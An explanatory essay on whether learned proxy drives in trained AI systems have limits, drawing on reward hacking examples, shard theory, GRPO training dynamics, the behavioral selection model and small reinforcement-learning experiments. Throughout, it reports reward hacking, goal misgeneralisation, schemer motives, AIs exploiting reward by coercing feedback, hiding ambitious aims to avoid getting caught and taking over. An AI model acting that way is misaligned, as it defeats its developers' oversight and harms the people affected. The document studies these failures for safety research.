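# Whether learned proxy drives in AI systems are bounded by other goals and context

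## What is a learned proxy drive, and what could limit one?

Developers train most modern AI systems instead of writing out rules for them. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the system acts, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For neural networks, the algorithm is usually gradient descent, which moves each of the network's numerical parameters a small step in the direction that improves the score. The result is a policy, a trained rule that maps what the system observes to what it does.

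Developers can rarely measure the goal they intend for an AI system, such as giving answers that help people. Instead, they reward something measurable that tends to go with it, such as a thumbs-up from the reader, which is called a proxy reward. A learned proxy drive is a lasting tendency, acquired in training, to bring about something that was associated with reward but is not the intended goal. A chatbot that flatters its users whether or not it helps them may have one.

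Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation are related terms for failures in behaviour, whatever drives lie behind them. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward in ways the developers did not intend. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that was meant to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and human judges rewarded it because it looked like it was grasping the ball. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing the wrong goal in situations unlike those in training. In the paper's example, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys long after it had any use for them.

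### A taste for sugar

The human sweet tooth is the standard example, with natural selection in place of the training process. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition. An appetite for healthy food as such would have required genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of which foods are healthy, and for a link from that knowledge to desire. Linking sweet tastes to an existing system of pleasure was far easier, and it worked where food was scarce. A World Economic Forum article (2015) reports one hypothesis about how it worked. Richard Johnson, a professor of medicine, proposes that a mutation during a period of starvation some 15 million years ago led our apelike ancestors to store even small amounts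 of fructose as fat. Sweet foods tended to be nutritious, and better-nourished people tended to have more children. Then people learned to make sweets, and the tastiest foods available became bad for them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of squirrels, which don't plan for winter but hoard nuts because ancestors with that urge survived more often. They argue that gradient descent similarly strengthens whichever mechanism most easily produces better scores, even if that mechanism is an urge nobody wanted.

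People disagree about how far the analogy between natural selection and gradient descent holds. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run the AI company Mechanize, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that natural selection acts only on the genome, which holds very little of what a brain comes to contain, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a closer parallel, and give the example of someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, who will very probably condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that the two processes differ, but say the relevant similarity is that both blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour.

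How predictable our tastes were is also disputed. Observers who knew our evolutionary history could have foreseen a craving for fat, sugar and salt. But the book argues, according to *And it was surprisingly good*, that they would have had no reason to name ice cream over bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Falk Lieder, commenting on *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks that our liking for ice cream was predictable. The kind of food was surely easier to foresee than the particular favourite. But these objections mostly concern which drives training produces and how far they lie from the intended goal. If Barnett and colleagues are right, that gap is smaller than the sugar example suggests. Whether a drive, once acquired, has an upper limit is a separate question, and the sweet tooth is evidence for both sides of it.

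### The dispute

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, sets out the pessimistic case in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. On this view, AIs built with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour. The world such an AI most wants will contain almost nothing that humans value. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so building one leads to it.

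The argument depends heavily on the word "most". An ordinary love of sweetness, with ordinary means, leads to pudding. But if something able to rearrange the world pursued sweetness to its fullest satisfaction, it would produce whatever triggers the sensation most intensely and leave no room for anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a mixture of drives would help, because among many preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended" (a line Carlsmith quotes from the book).

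The reply is that people with a sweet tooth do not fill the world with sugar. Their appetite fades during a meal, they also want to keep their teeth and their money, and they go much of the day without thinking about cake until they pass a bakery. Carlsmith makes the point about motives in general. An AI with a drive that gives it a reason to seize power may still decide against doing so, because its aversion to certain kinds of action, or to the results of a failed attempt, outweighs that reason. Katja Grace goes further in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), arguing that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Shard theory, which describes learned values as many separate influences that particular contexts activate, builds on similar observations.

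The reply is weak evidence because it rests on one species, whose members have roughly equal abilities and keep one another in check. Nobody has observed how a sweet tooth affects the behaviour of a creature far more powerful than its neighbours.

### A simple notation

Some notation helps to keep the possible limits apart. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on stand for the amounts of different goods, such as sugar or money. The total value of a situation to the agent is then

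V = w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ)

where each weight *w* says how much a good matters and each function *f* says how its value changes with the amount. A satiable drive has a function that levels off, so that its pull falls to almost nothing once the agent has enough. An open-ended drive has one that keeps rising, so that more is always noticeably better.

Suppose sugar has a weight of 10 and the function 1 − e^(−x), which flattens quickly, while money has a weight of 1 and the function *x*, a straight line. The first portion of sugar adds about 6.3 to the total, the second 2.3, the third 0.9 and the sixth only 0.04. Each unit of money adds exactly 1. An agent that repeatedly chooses between a portion of sugar and a unit of money will take sugar twice and then only money, even though sugar has ten times the weight. How the agent uses a surplus depends much more on the shapes of the functions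 than on the weights.

Value can also grow logarithmically with the amount of what a drive seeks. It then never levels off, but each further unit of value requires multiplying the amount by the same factor, so the pull toward more weakens without disappearing. Or value can peak and then fall, as with salt in the body. This is the pattern in homeostasis, which keeps several internal quantities near target levels because too much is as bad as too little.

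We can write down V without claiming that a real system maximises it. An expected-utility maximiser always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Grace points out that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so every real goal-directed thing falls short of it. She calls these things "pseudo-agents" and places them on a rough spectrum that starts with the thermostat.

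### Four kinds of limit

Someone might leave cake on the plate for at least four reasons. Discussions of AI often treat these as the same, even though they lead to different predictions about behavior when circumstances change.

Satiation depends on the shape of *f*, which flattens once the person has had enough. To test for it, an experimenter supplies plenty of the object, leaves every other incentive unchanged, and watches whether effort drops. If the system keeps collecting despite having a large stock, the drive is open-ended, at least over the range tested. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a version of this test for AI systems in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*. The AI chooses between a guaranteed outcome, such as a good score or a sum of money, and a gamble with a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral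 one. The experimenter looks for the guaranteed outcome that the AI values about as much as the gamble. Measured from the neutral outcome, this guaranteed outcome is worth about 99% as much as the best one, so an AI that receives it is very near the plateau.

The test covers only outcomes that developers can easily grant, and Redwood Research concedes that it offers no protection against ambitious aims that the AI does not reveal. It is also hard to run. In the post's trial on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model reluctantly picked a charitable donation in one of two samples and refused both options in the other. Two samples are too few to draw conclusions about the model's drives, but if a system refuses to choose, the experimenter cannot plot a curve.

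Training saturation, in which learning slows, is different from satiation. Once a rewarded behaviour is reliable, further training hardly changes the policy. But the learned drive may still be open-ended, so that the system keeps pursuing more however much it has already obtained.

Competition limits a drive when the desire remains but something else outweighs it, as when a dieter refuses cake she still craves. In the notation, more of one good means less of another that adds more to the total. Ngo and colleagues allow for this in trained policies, which may learn several goals, some intended and some not, that interact as conflicting psychological drives do in people. The way to detect competition is to change only how much pursuing the drive harms the other goals. If the dieter eats a cake she believes is harmless, competition was holding her back. If a system pursues the object however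 much this harms its other goals, or abstains even when abstaining serves none of them, competition does not govern its behaviour.

A context-dependent drive influences behaviour only in situations with certain features, so its weight *w* is large in some settings and close to zero elsewhere. For example, according to studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced. Researchers can test for context dependence in the same way, by holding the amounts and the costs constant and varying the cues. Grace imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". This robot could keep a house tidy but would have no tendency to look for new ways to tidy an unfamiliar building.

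But narrow training does not guarantee a narrow drive. Ngo and colleagues note that InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French. They also observe that people, who evolved to seek the approval of those around them, now seek it from strangers across the world. If a drive persists when the familiar cues are gone, either context does not limit it or its trigger is more abstract than the experimenter supposed.

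Weak optimisation can limit a drive without being part of V. The agent would gain from more of the good, but training has fitted its motives only loosely to the reward, or it lacks the ability to get more. Squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where the nuts are. The sweet tooth was limited in this way for most of its history. Sugar was so scarce that watching a forager with a handful of berries could not have shown whether the forager's appetite for sugar had a ceiling. The test for this kind of limit is to add training, search time or better tools while leaving the object of the drive unchanged. If pursuit grows in step, weak optimisation was the limit, and if pursuit stays the same, something else is limiting the drive.

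*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how reinforcement learning makes an AI's motivations approximate future reward more and more closely. Once the approximation is too close, the AI exploits errors in the reward, for instance by forcing people to give it positive feedback. This is one route to overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the intended goal starts to suffer. Weak optimisation is the least dependable of these limits, because developers remove it whenever they make a system more capable.

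### Limits in the wrong place

A limit on a drive is safe only if the drive levels off before it causes harm. Appetite keeps people from eating sugar without end, but for many it stops them well after the sugar has begun to harm them. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that would be content with the resources of a single solar system. Its drives are satiable, but that would not help us if the solar system were ours.

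Context can fail in the same way. A silent leak doesn't trigger the beaver's urge to repair, even though it drains the pond like any other leak. If an AI's restraint, rather than its unwanted drive, depends on cues from training, the restraint may be missing in an unfamiliar situation where people need it.

A competing drive limits a proxy drive only as well as the competing drive matches its intended purpose. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some that the policy classifies as honest but we would not.

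Satisfying one drive can also leave a worse one in control. Redwood Research gives a deliberately simple example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and hostile to its developers' aims. Once the easy motives are fully satisfied, the ambitious ones direct nearly everything the AI does, although the satisfied motives still give it a strong reason not to get caught.

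## Why might training produce drives that are limited?

Shard theory is the fullest attempt to explain why ordinary training might give a system many limited drives instead of one that overrides the rest. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, present it in a series of essays on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. The theory is modelled on humans, and the podcast AXRP (2023), in an interview with Quintin Pope, introduced it as an attempt to find what AI training has in common with the learning a person does within a lifetime. Like Barnett and colleagues, Pope thinks natural selection is a poor analogy for training. The theory therefore addresses how a child comes to like sweets rather than why humans as a species like them.

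### How reward builds a shard

David Udell's overview, also titled *Shard Theory*, describes a baby who accidentally gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers innate reward circuitry that is too crude to recognise a lollipop. Udell suggests, as a plausible guess, that this circuitry strengthens whatever was different about the brain's activity in the half minute or so before the sugar arrived. Part of that activity was a response to seeing a bright red disc in the middle of his view, and it moved his hand towards the disc. The response is now more likely when a red disc appears, and it strengthens further if it leads to sugar again. Random twitches from the same half minute are also strengthened, but they don't reliably lead to sugar, so at most they survive as tics.

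Responses then link up into clusters called shards. If a child's crying brings a lollipop into view and the child reaches for it, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by the Berkeley AI research centre CHAI, gives a social example. A friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard" that affects behaviour when the friend is nearby.

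A drive that forms in this way should depend on context, because reward strengthened it only in certain kinds of situations. It should also compete with other drives. A baby encounters sugar alongside parents, toys and kitchens, and anything the baby can recognise that tends to go with reward gains some influence over what the baby does.

Udell illustrates competition between values with a student who turns down the most prestigious law school. The salary would serve most of her aims, but she expects the school to strengthen an egotistical streak she dislikes, so she declines while her other values still outweigh it. Udell gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it would be. In a less reassuring example, a drinker avoids bars for weeks, then comes across a drink and binges. The drinker's other values controlled his craving only by keeping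 him away from its triggers, so their control depended on his context.

### Reward as a cause of motives

Turner's best-known claim is that "reward is not the optimization target". The learning algorithm uses reward to change the network, but the network need not represent reward at all. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the scores of its actions, each update is

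change in parameters ∝ reward × (the direction that makes the action just taken more likely)

Under this rule, the trained system need not want reward. Turner imagines people who train a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which concerned rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, its motives are still about rubbish and give it no reason to press the button. They even give it a reason not to, since pressing would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor.

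The claim is narrower than the slogan suggests, because Turner limits it to methods that learn what to do without planning through a model of the environment. The chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, searches for moves that a learned evaluator rates highly. Shard theorists reply that AlphaZero uses the evaluator as a tool, and that its computation is still about the chess position. *Reward is the optimization target*, a critical response, restates the claim in a weaker form, saying that running a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that maximises reward. One reply to it concedes that using "agents" to mean "policy networks" had caused confusion.

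Turner's original argument is weaker for language models. He argued that a system early in training is no more likely to think "this will bring reward" than "this will make the wall blue", so reward has no such thought to strengthen. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text before any reinforcement learning begins. That text includes discussion of reward, and training on human feedback may well strengthen the model's thoughts about it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether reward becomes a goal for today's chatbots. Turner had always expected capable systems to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary motive.

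### A candy shard with gaps

Turner describes a taste for candy as a few thousand small rules. One makes a person grab a piece in plain view. Another makes getting candy a goal when she is hungry and low on sugar and already has a plan that could lead to some. A third makes her salivate when she hears the word. If we deleted the third rule or changed the hunger level that triggers the second, she would still like candy. Her taste for it only has to work in enough of the situations she meets, not in every conceivable one.

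Turner responds to the worry that a wide enough search will exploit any small error in an AI's values, as with the policy whose concept of honesty was slightly off. He thinks this worry assumes that an AI's values are used to score every possible plan while the rest of its mind searches for the highest score. He compares two children. One wants his mother to think he is working hard, so he benefits from any trick that makes her overrate him. The other wants to work hard, and such tricks don't help him do that. In Turner's terms, the second child's values steer his optimisation rather than being its target. Similarly, an AI that valued diamonds could predict that searching for plans that fool its own judgement would produce few diamonds, and would search for other plans instead.

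The contrast is less sharp in Turner's own rough program for a diamond-seeking agent, which scores the predicted consequences of a plan, generates five changes to it and accepts the first that scores better. The program still relies on a score that could be wrong, but is protected by how little it searches. Suppose several plans are equally good and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the best-looking of three, it overrates its choice by about 0.85 on average, compared with about 3.2 if it picks from a thousand. A more capable system can consider more plans, so Turner's argument holds only if the system also gets correspondingly better at avoiding plans it overrates.

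Turner's argument also does not set a limit on any drive. He accepts that a superintelligent system that mainly valued paperclips and cared nothing for people would kill us, but he argues that a rough version of the right value may be good enough.

### Why training updates fade

If reward kept strengthening a shard at the same rate forever, the shard might come to drown out all the others. A simple calculation shows why this often doesn't happen. Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ and two possible actions. It takes the rewarded action with probability

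p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The rewarded action scores 1 and the other scores 0. A policy-gradient method multiplies the score by the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability changes with θ. For the rewarded action that rate is 1 − p. The policy takes this action a fraction p of the time, and the other action adds nothing because its score is 0. The expected update is therefore

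p × 1 × (1 − p) = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. When the behaviour is 99% reliable, training strengthens it at about a twenty-fifth of the rate at p = 0.5. If θ moves at exactly the expected rate from p = 0.5, it takes about 13 units of training time to reach 0.9, 108 to reach 0.99 and 1,013 to reach 0.999. In this pattern, training saturation, θ keeps growing, but each additional nine of reliability takes roughly ten times as much training.

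The formula is symmetrical, so the update is also 0.0099 when p is 0.01. Training hardly strengthens a behaviour that the system rarely tries, however well it would score, so some habits never form for lack of exploration. Saturation only slows the growth of habits that are already established.

Many language models learn by a different rule. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares the scores within the group. Each answer has an advantage,

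A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. As *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, if every answer in a group gets the same score, the numerator of each advantage is zero, and a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes nothing to learning. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) states this result as a theorem, which holds whether the answers are all right or all wrong.

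*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as accuracy rises during training, most answers end up with advantages near zero while the few remaining failures receive increasingly large penalties. For example, when four of eight answers are correct, the advantages are +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each failure. When seven are correct, the advantages are +0.38 for each correct answer and −2.65 for the failure.

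Normalisation also slows the rate at which updates shrink as the model becomes more reliable. In the one-parameter example with a very large group, the expected update is the square root of p(1 − p), which is still about 0.1 at 99% reliability. In small groups, updates shrink largely because more groups are unanimous, and a unanimous group produces no update. Eight answers that are each correct with probability 0.9 will all be correct 43% of the time, and at 0.99 this rises to 92%.

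*EP-GRPO* (2026) found that 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.77%) produced groups with no variation in score, in a standard run on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In those steps, the only influence on the model was a penalty that keeps it close to an earlier version of itself. But the count includes groups in which every answer was wrong, so it overstates how often the model had mastered the problem. *Train Less, Learn More* found that training checkpoints with a larger share of problems with no correct answers tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.86).

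### How much protection saturation gives

Saturation limits how strongly training reinforces a drive, but not how widely the drive applies. Suppose that during training the sweets are always red and always in the kitchen, and that each cue has its own parameter, starting at zero. The two parameters get identical updates, which fade as the habit becomes reliable. When the child takes the sweets 99% of the time, each parameter supplies half of the required total of about 4.6. If the red sweets are then moved to the garden, only the color cue remains and the total falls to 2.3, but the child still takes them 91% of the time.

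The fade also depends on a ceiling, which in the example was 1 for both the probability and the score. Suppose the policy chooses a quantity, such as the length of an answer, from a bell curve with mean μ, and the score equals that quantity. The expected score is then μ, so the expected update to μ is 1, whether μ is ten or ten thousand. Group normalisation can also hide the difference between small and large gains. If half the answers in a group score 100 and the other half 101, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. A proxy reward with no upper limit can therefore keep strengthening the drive towards it long after further gains have stopped mattering.

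Developers also regard fading updates as wasted computation and work to prevent them. *DSPO* (2025) trains only on groups that contain both successes and failures, which keeps training focused on tasks the model hasn't yet mastered. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial answers with a score of zero to groups in which every answer was correct, so that these groups produce updates again. With eight correct answers and one artificial failure, the advantage of each correct answer rises from zero to a third. Adding more failures increases the advantage further, although the paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance.

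*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) adds a reward for diversity to the reward for accuracy. When all the answers are equally accurate, only their differences in diversity affect the update. The developers chose to reward diversity, but a badly chosen reward, such as one for sounding confident, would work the same way. It would have the most influence on questions the model already answers correctly.

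### Many weak constraints

The idea that having many motives would restrain any single one is older than shard theory. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), Richard Loosemore criticized several well-known scenarios, including one in which an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that they assume an AI that holds its goals as explicit statements, calculates the expected utility of each outcome and acts on the result without questioning it. He proposed an alternative called swarm relaxation, in which huge numbers of simple elements keep adjusting to one another to satisfy many weak constraints at once. Motivation would work the same way, so no single goal statement could make the whole system fail. Loosemore said that human minds work roughly like this, and that about seven billion of them existed at the time, while no general intelligence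 of the kind assumed in the scenarios did.

He also made an argument from consistency. A superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong, so it would be ignoring its own knowledge if it carried on after its programmers told it that the drip plan was an obvious mistake. A system that habitually did this would never have become superintelligent.

In the discussion below the essay, a commenter objected that an AI programmed to maximise a coded definition of benevolence could know that people meant something else and have no motive to care. Loosemore answered that this repeated the standard story without engaging with his case against it. The objection seems to me to work against the argument from consistency, because the AI in the story need not be mistaken about the facts. It is weaker against the idea of many constraints, because a system built that way has no single definition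 to maximise.

Whether the constraints would hold depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose a hundred constraints each misjudge a plan by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If half the variance of each error comes from a shared source, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and adding more constraints hardly reduces it. Constraints that a network learned from one flawed proxy reward would share a source of error in this way. Loosemore also expected swarm-like systems to be inherently stable. Today's neural networks aren't quite what he described, but they also spread their knowledge over many simple elements, and they still engage in reward hacking.

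### Objections to shard theory

Critics of shard theory, several of them sympathetic, object that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. If every learned computation counts as a shard, the theory only names whatever training produces. Turner himself has said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake. Its defenders respond that it makes predictions about people. Experimenters got ordinary people to obey cruel orders by using an authoritative man in a lab coat, the kind of figure people have learned to defer to. If a chihuahua had worked as well, that would have counted against the theory. Udell calls it a research programme and says its attempt is "probably not going to pan out". Later experiments looked for shards directly in maze-solving networks.

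The human evidence is also open to dispute. Twin studies suggest that people's attitudes are partly heritable, which fits poorly with the claim that we learn our values almost from scratch. Turner replies that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, though evolution can hardly have encoded mathematics in the genome. Genes may affect how well parts of the brain learn without fixing what they learn. If the critics are right, however, some human restraint may come from inborn mechanisms that AI systems lack. Udell admits that crude reward circuitry also doesn't explain how people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes.

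Shard theorists also hope that developers can shape a system's values reliably by choosing what to reward and when. Critics point out that small networks that learned the same arithmetic task from the same data, and differed only in their random starting values, arrived at solutions with different numbers of internal components, between three and five. Udell replies that precision may not be necessary, because even if only some of a system's shards carry human values, those shards can bargain for what we care about, provided they survive as the system becomes more capable.

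The objection most relevant to limits starts from the fact that training favours whatever scores well. In a narrow set of tasks, many features correlate with reward, but as the tasks multiply, fewer correlate with it in all of them. Eventually, a system that aims at reward itself should outscore one that aims at anything else.

Turner replies that selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for everything that always came with reward in training. He adds that selection can only act on traits that arise. Wolves with sniper rifles would be extremely fit, but no wolf has evolved one. Similarly, if a game had a glitch that gave a million points after 300 exact moves, a system that never happened to make those moves would never learn to use it. These replies show that selecting for reward doesn't guarantee a system that seeks it. They are less persuasive for a language model that has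 already learned what reward is, because it can come up with the idea of seeking reward without first doing so by chance.

### Which motives does training select?

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, posted on the Alignment Forum in December 2025, treats the disagreement as a question about cause and effect. A motive here is any computation that influences an AI's actions. It is fitter the more the actions it produces in training would cause it to keep that influence once the AI is in use. In the post's example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for getting high scores from a reward model, a network that rates its answers. An agent that wants only to write correct code will lose some reward whenever a test is faulty or the reward model gives flattery a higher score, so the intended motive is not the fittest.

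Three kinds of motive do better. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something closely tied to keeping their influence. Schemers want something further off, such as long-term power, and earn reward to get it. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing the tests and pleasing the reward model, which together earn as much reward as possible. Shard theory predicts something like a kludge, though not necessarily one that earns the maximum reward.

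The post's main argument against kludges is that they do badly in new situations. When an AI enters an unfamiliar training environment, it has no narrow motive suited to it, but it may still know which actions would score highly. Training then strengthens the general motive that led to those actions. Across a hundred environments, a general motive may be strengthened in all of them and a narrow motive in only one. Saturation adds to this effect because old tasks that the narrow motives handle well produce few updates, and methods such as the filter in *DSPO* concentrate training on tasks the system hasn't yet mastered.

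On the other hand, developers may use only a handful of reward functions, in which case one motive for each would be enough. Narrow habits are also quicker to run than reasoning about reward. And many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned reward, because they never tried them. By contrast, Redwood Research's follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers*, argues that seeking reward, like several closely related goals, is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The original post doesn't decide between the two sides, and treats fitness as one important influence among several.

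The answer matters because the three families can behave identically in training and differ widely afterwards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by the same author, argues that a capable reward-seeker has an incentive to find new ways of getting reward as they become available, while a kludge that training has tuned to familiar situations is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. This is the best reason in the model to expect mixed drives to be safer. According to the original post, however, some mixtures would favour taking over the world once the chance arose, so mixed drives are not necessarily limited. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out the cultural processes by which AIs might influence one another, as well as reflection, which may shape AI motives more than anything else.

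Anthropic's *The persona selection model* starts from pretraining instead. A model that learns to predict human writing has to simulate human characters, and later training, on this account, draws on those characters. If so, an AI's drives might have some ordinary human limits, because the character it plays has them. Choosing between these accounts requires evidence from situations where they predict different behaviour. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* finds that most current methods for studying a model's persona don't provide this evidence. They mainly describe behaviour under familiar conditions, where a model could pass every test and still have the drives the tests were meant to rule out.

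## What do small reinforcement-learning agents do when their learned goals conflict?

Experimenters can take two things that always occurred together in a small game-playing agent's training, separate them, and see which one the agent pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this kind. Its agents play simple arcade games from Procgen, a collection whose levels are generated by a program, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. Most of the agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Each agent sees only the current screen and has no memory of earlier ones.

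### A coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Moving right had earned as much in training as moving to the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

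When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 of 100,000), the agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation helped further. Training saturation may explain why so few levels were enough, since an agent that has mastered the ordinary levels can still learn from one where running right misses the coin.

Even the agents that had never seen the coin move seem to have been somewhat attracted to it, though their habit of running right was usually stronger. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible, and the real agents missed it less often.

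The training method uses two networks. An actor chooses the moves, and a critic estimates the reward still to come. The algorithm uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices. These estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, but the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The two networks had learned different proxies for the coin from the same reward. The critic doesn't choose moves, so its lower estimate beyond the wall could not stop the actor.

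### More keys than chests

The key-collecting agent that Ngo and colleagues describe comes from the same experiments. In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest and is then used up, and only opening chests earns reward. The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with the opposite ratio, where half the keys were useless. It routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

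The extra keys earned the agent no reward, and collecting them delayed opening the chests. Training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a chest opened 100 steps later was worth about 10% less. Langosco and colleagues do not report how many surplus keys the agent collected, so the strength of the habit is unclear.

This experiment is the clearest case of a learned drive that continues after the agent has enough. It comes close to the test for satiation because there was a surplus of keys and the incentives were unchanged. The agent didn't need a memory to detect that it had enough keys, because the screen showed both the remaining chests and the keys it was carrying. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in the inventory display instead of opening chests.

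The training mazes explain why the drive had no ceiling. An agent with *k* keys and *c* chests can open

min(*k*, *c*)

chests. This rises in a straight line until there are as many keys as chests, and then it is flat. In training *k* was always smaller than *c*, so the agent only ever experienced the straight part. A drive that levelled off at the right point and one that kept rising would have earned the same reward, and training had no way to favour the first.

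The result is limited by the modest number of keys in the mazes, and the agent might have lost interest if there had been hundreds. A reflex of moving towards any visible key would also be enough to produce the behaviour, so the agent need not have been keeping a running total of value.

### Experience of a surplus

An experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows how a learned proxy drive can acquire a limit. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield are destroyed. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once there are none.

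One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. The drive had weakened somewhat, since the agent's behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. Another agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, so it experienced periods without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random.

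The shield drive therefore became properly context-dependent when training included situations where shields were useless. The first agent had some relevant information, since it had earned points for eating apples but never for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in its short episodes.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent learned to limit its chopping only after it had overharvested. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing, and it learned continuously without resets. At first it chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop only when seven or more trees were standing. When the experimenters set the regrowth rate of an empty world to zero, the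 agent still drove the trees extinct, and recovery was impossible.

### Cheese or corner

A drive may also be limited because another one competes with it. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still went to the corner. Training with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner made them more likely to seek the cheese, but they kept some tendency to go to the corner until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a few levels with randomly placed coins made a big difference. Those coins could be anywhere in the level, whereas going to the corner still brought the maze agents close to the cheese.

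In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents in detail. During training, its cheese had always been in the top right five-by-five squares of a 25-by-25 grid. They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what they called the decision square.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so neither goal had displaced the other. Mini and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to try to predict the agent's choice from three distances. These were the number of steps along the path from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two points, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner. The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any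 of these distances increased.

These predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They made over a third fewer errors, so the agent's choice depends on the layout of the maze, though much remains unexplained.

Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. Their evidence is that straight-line distance still helped predict the agent's choice when they accounted for path length. Walls make straight-line distance a poor guide to how quickly the agent can reach the cheese, so a policy that only minimised steps would generally ignore that distance.

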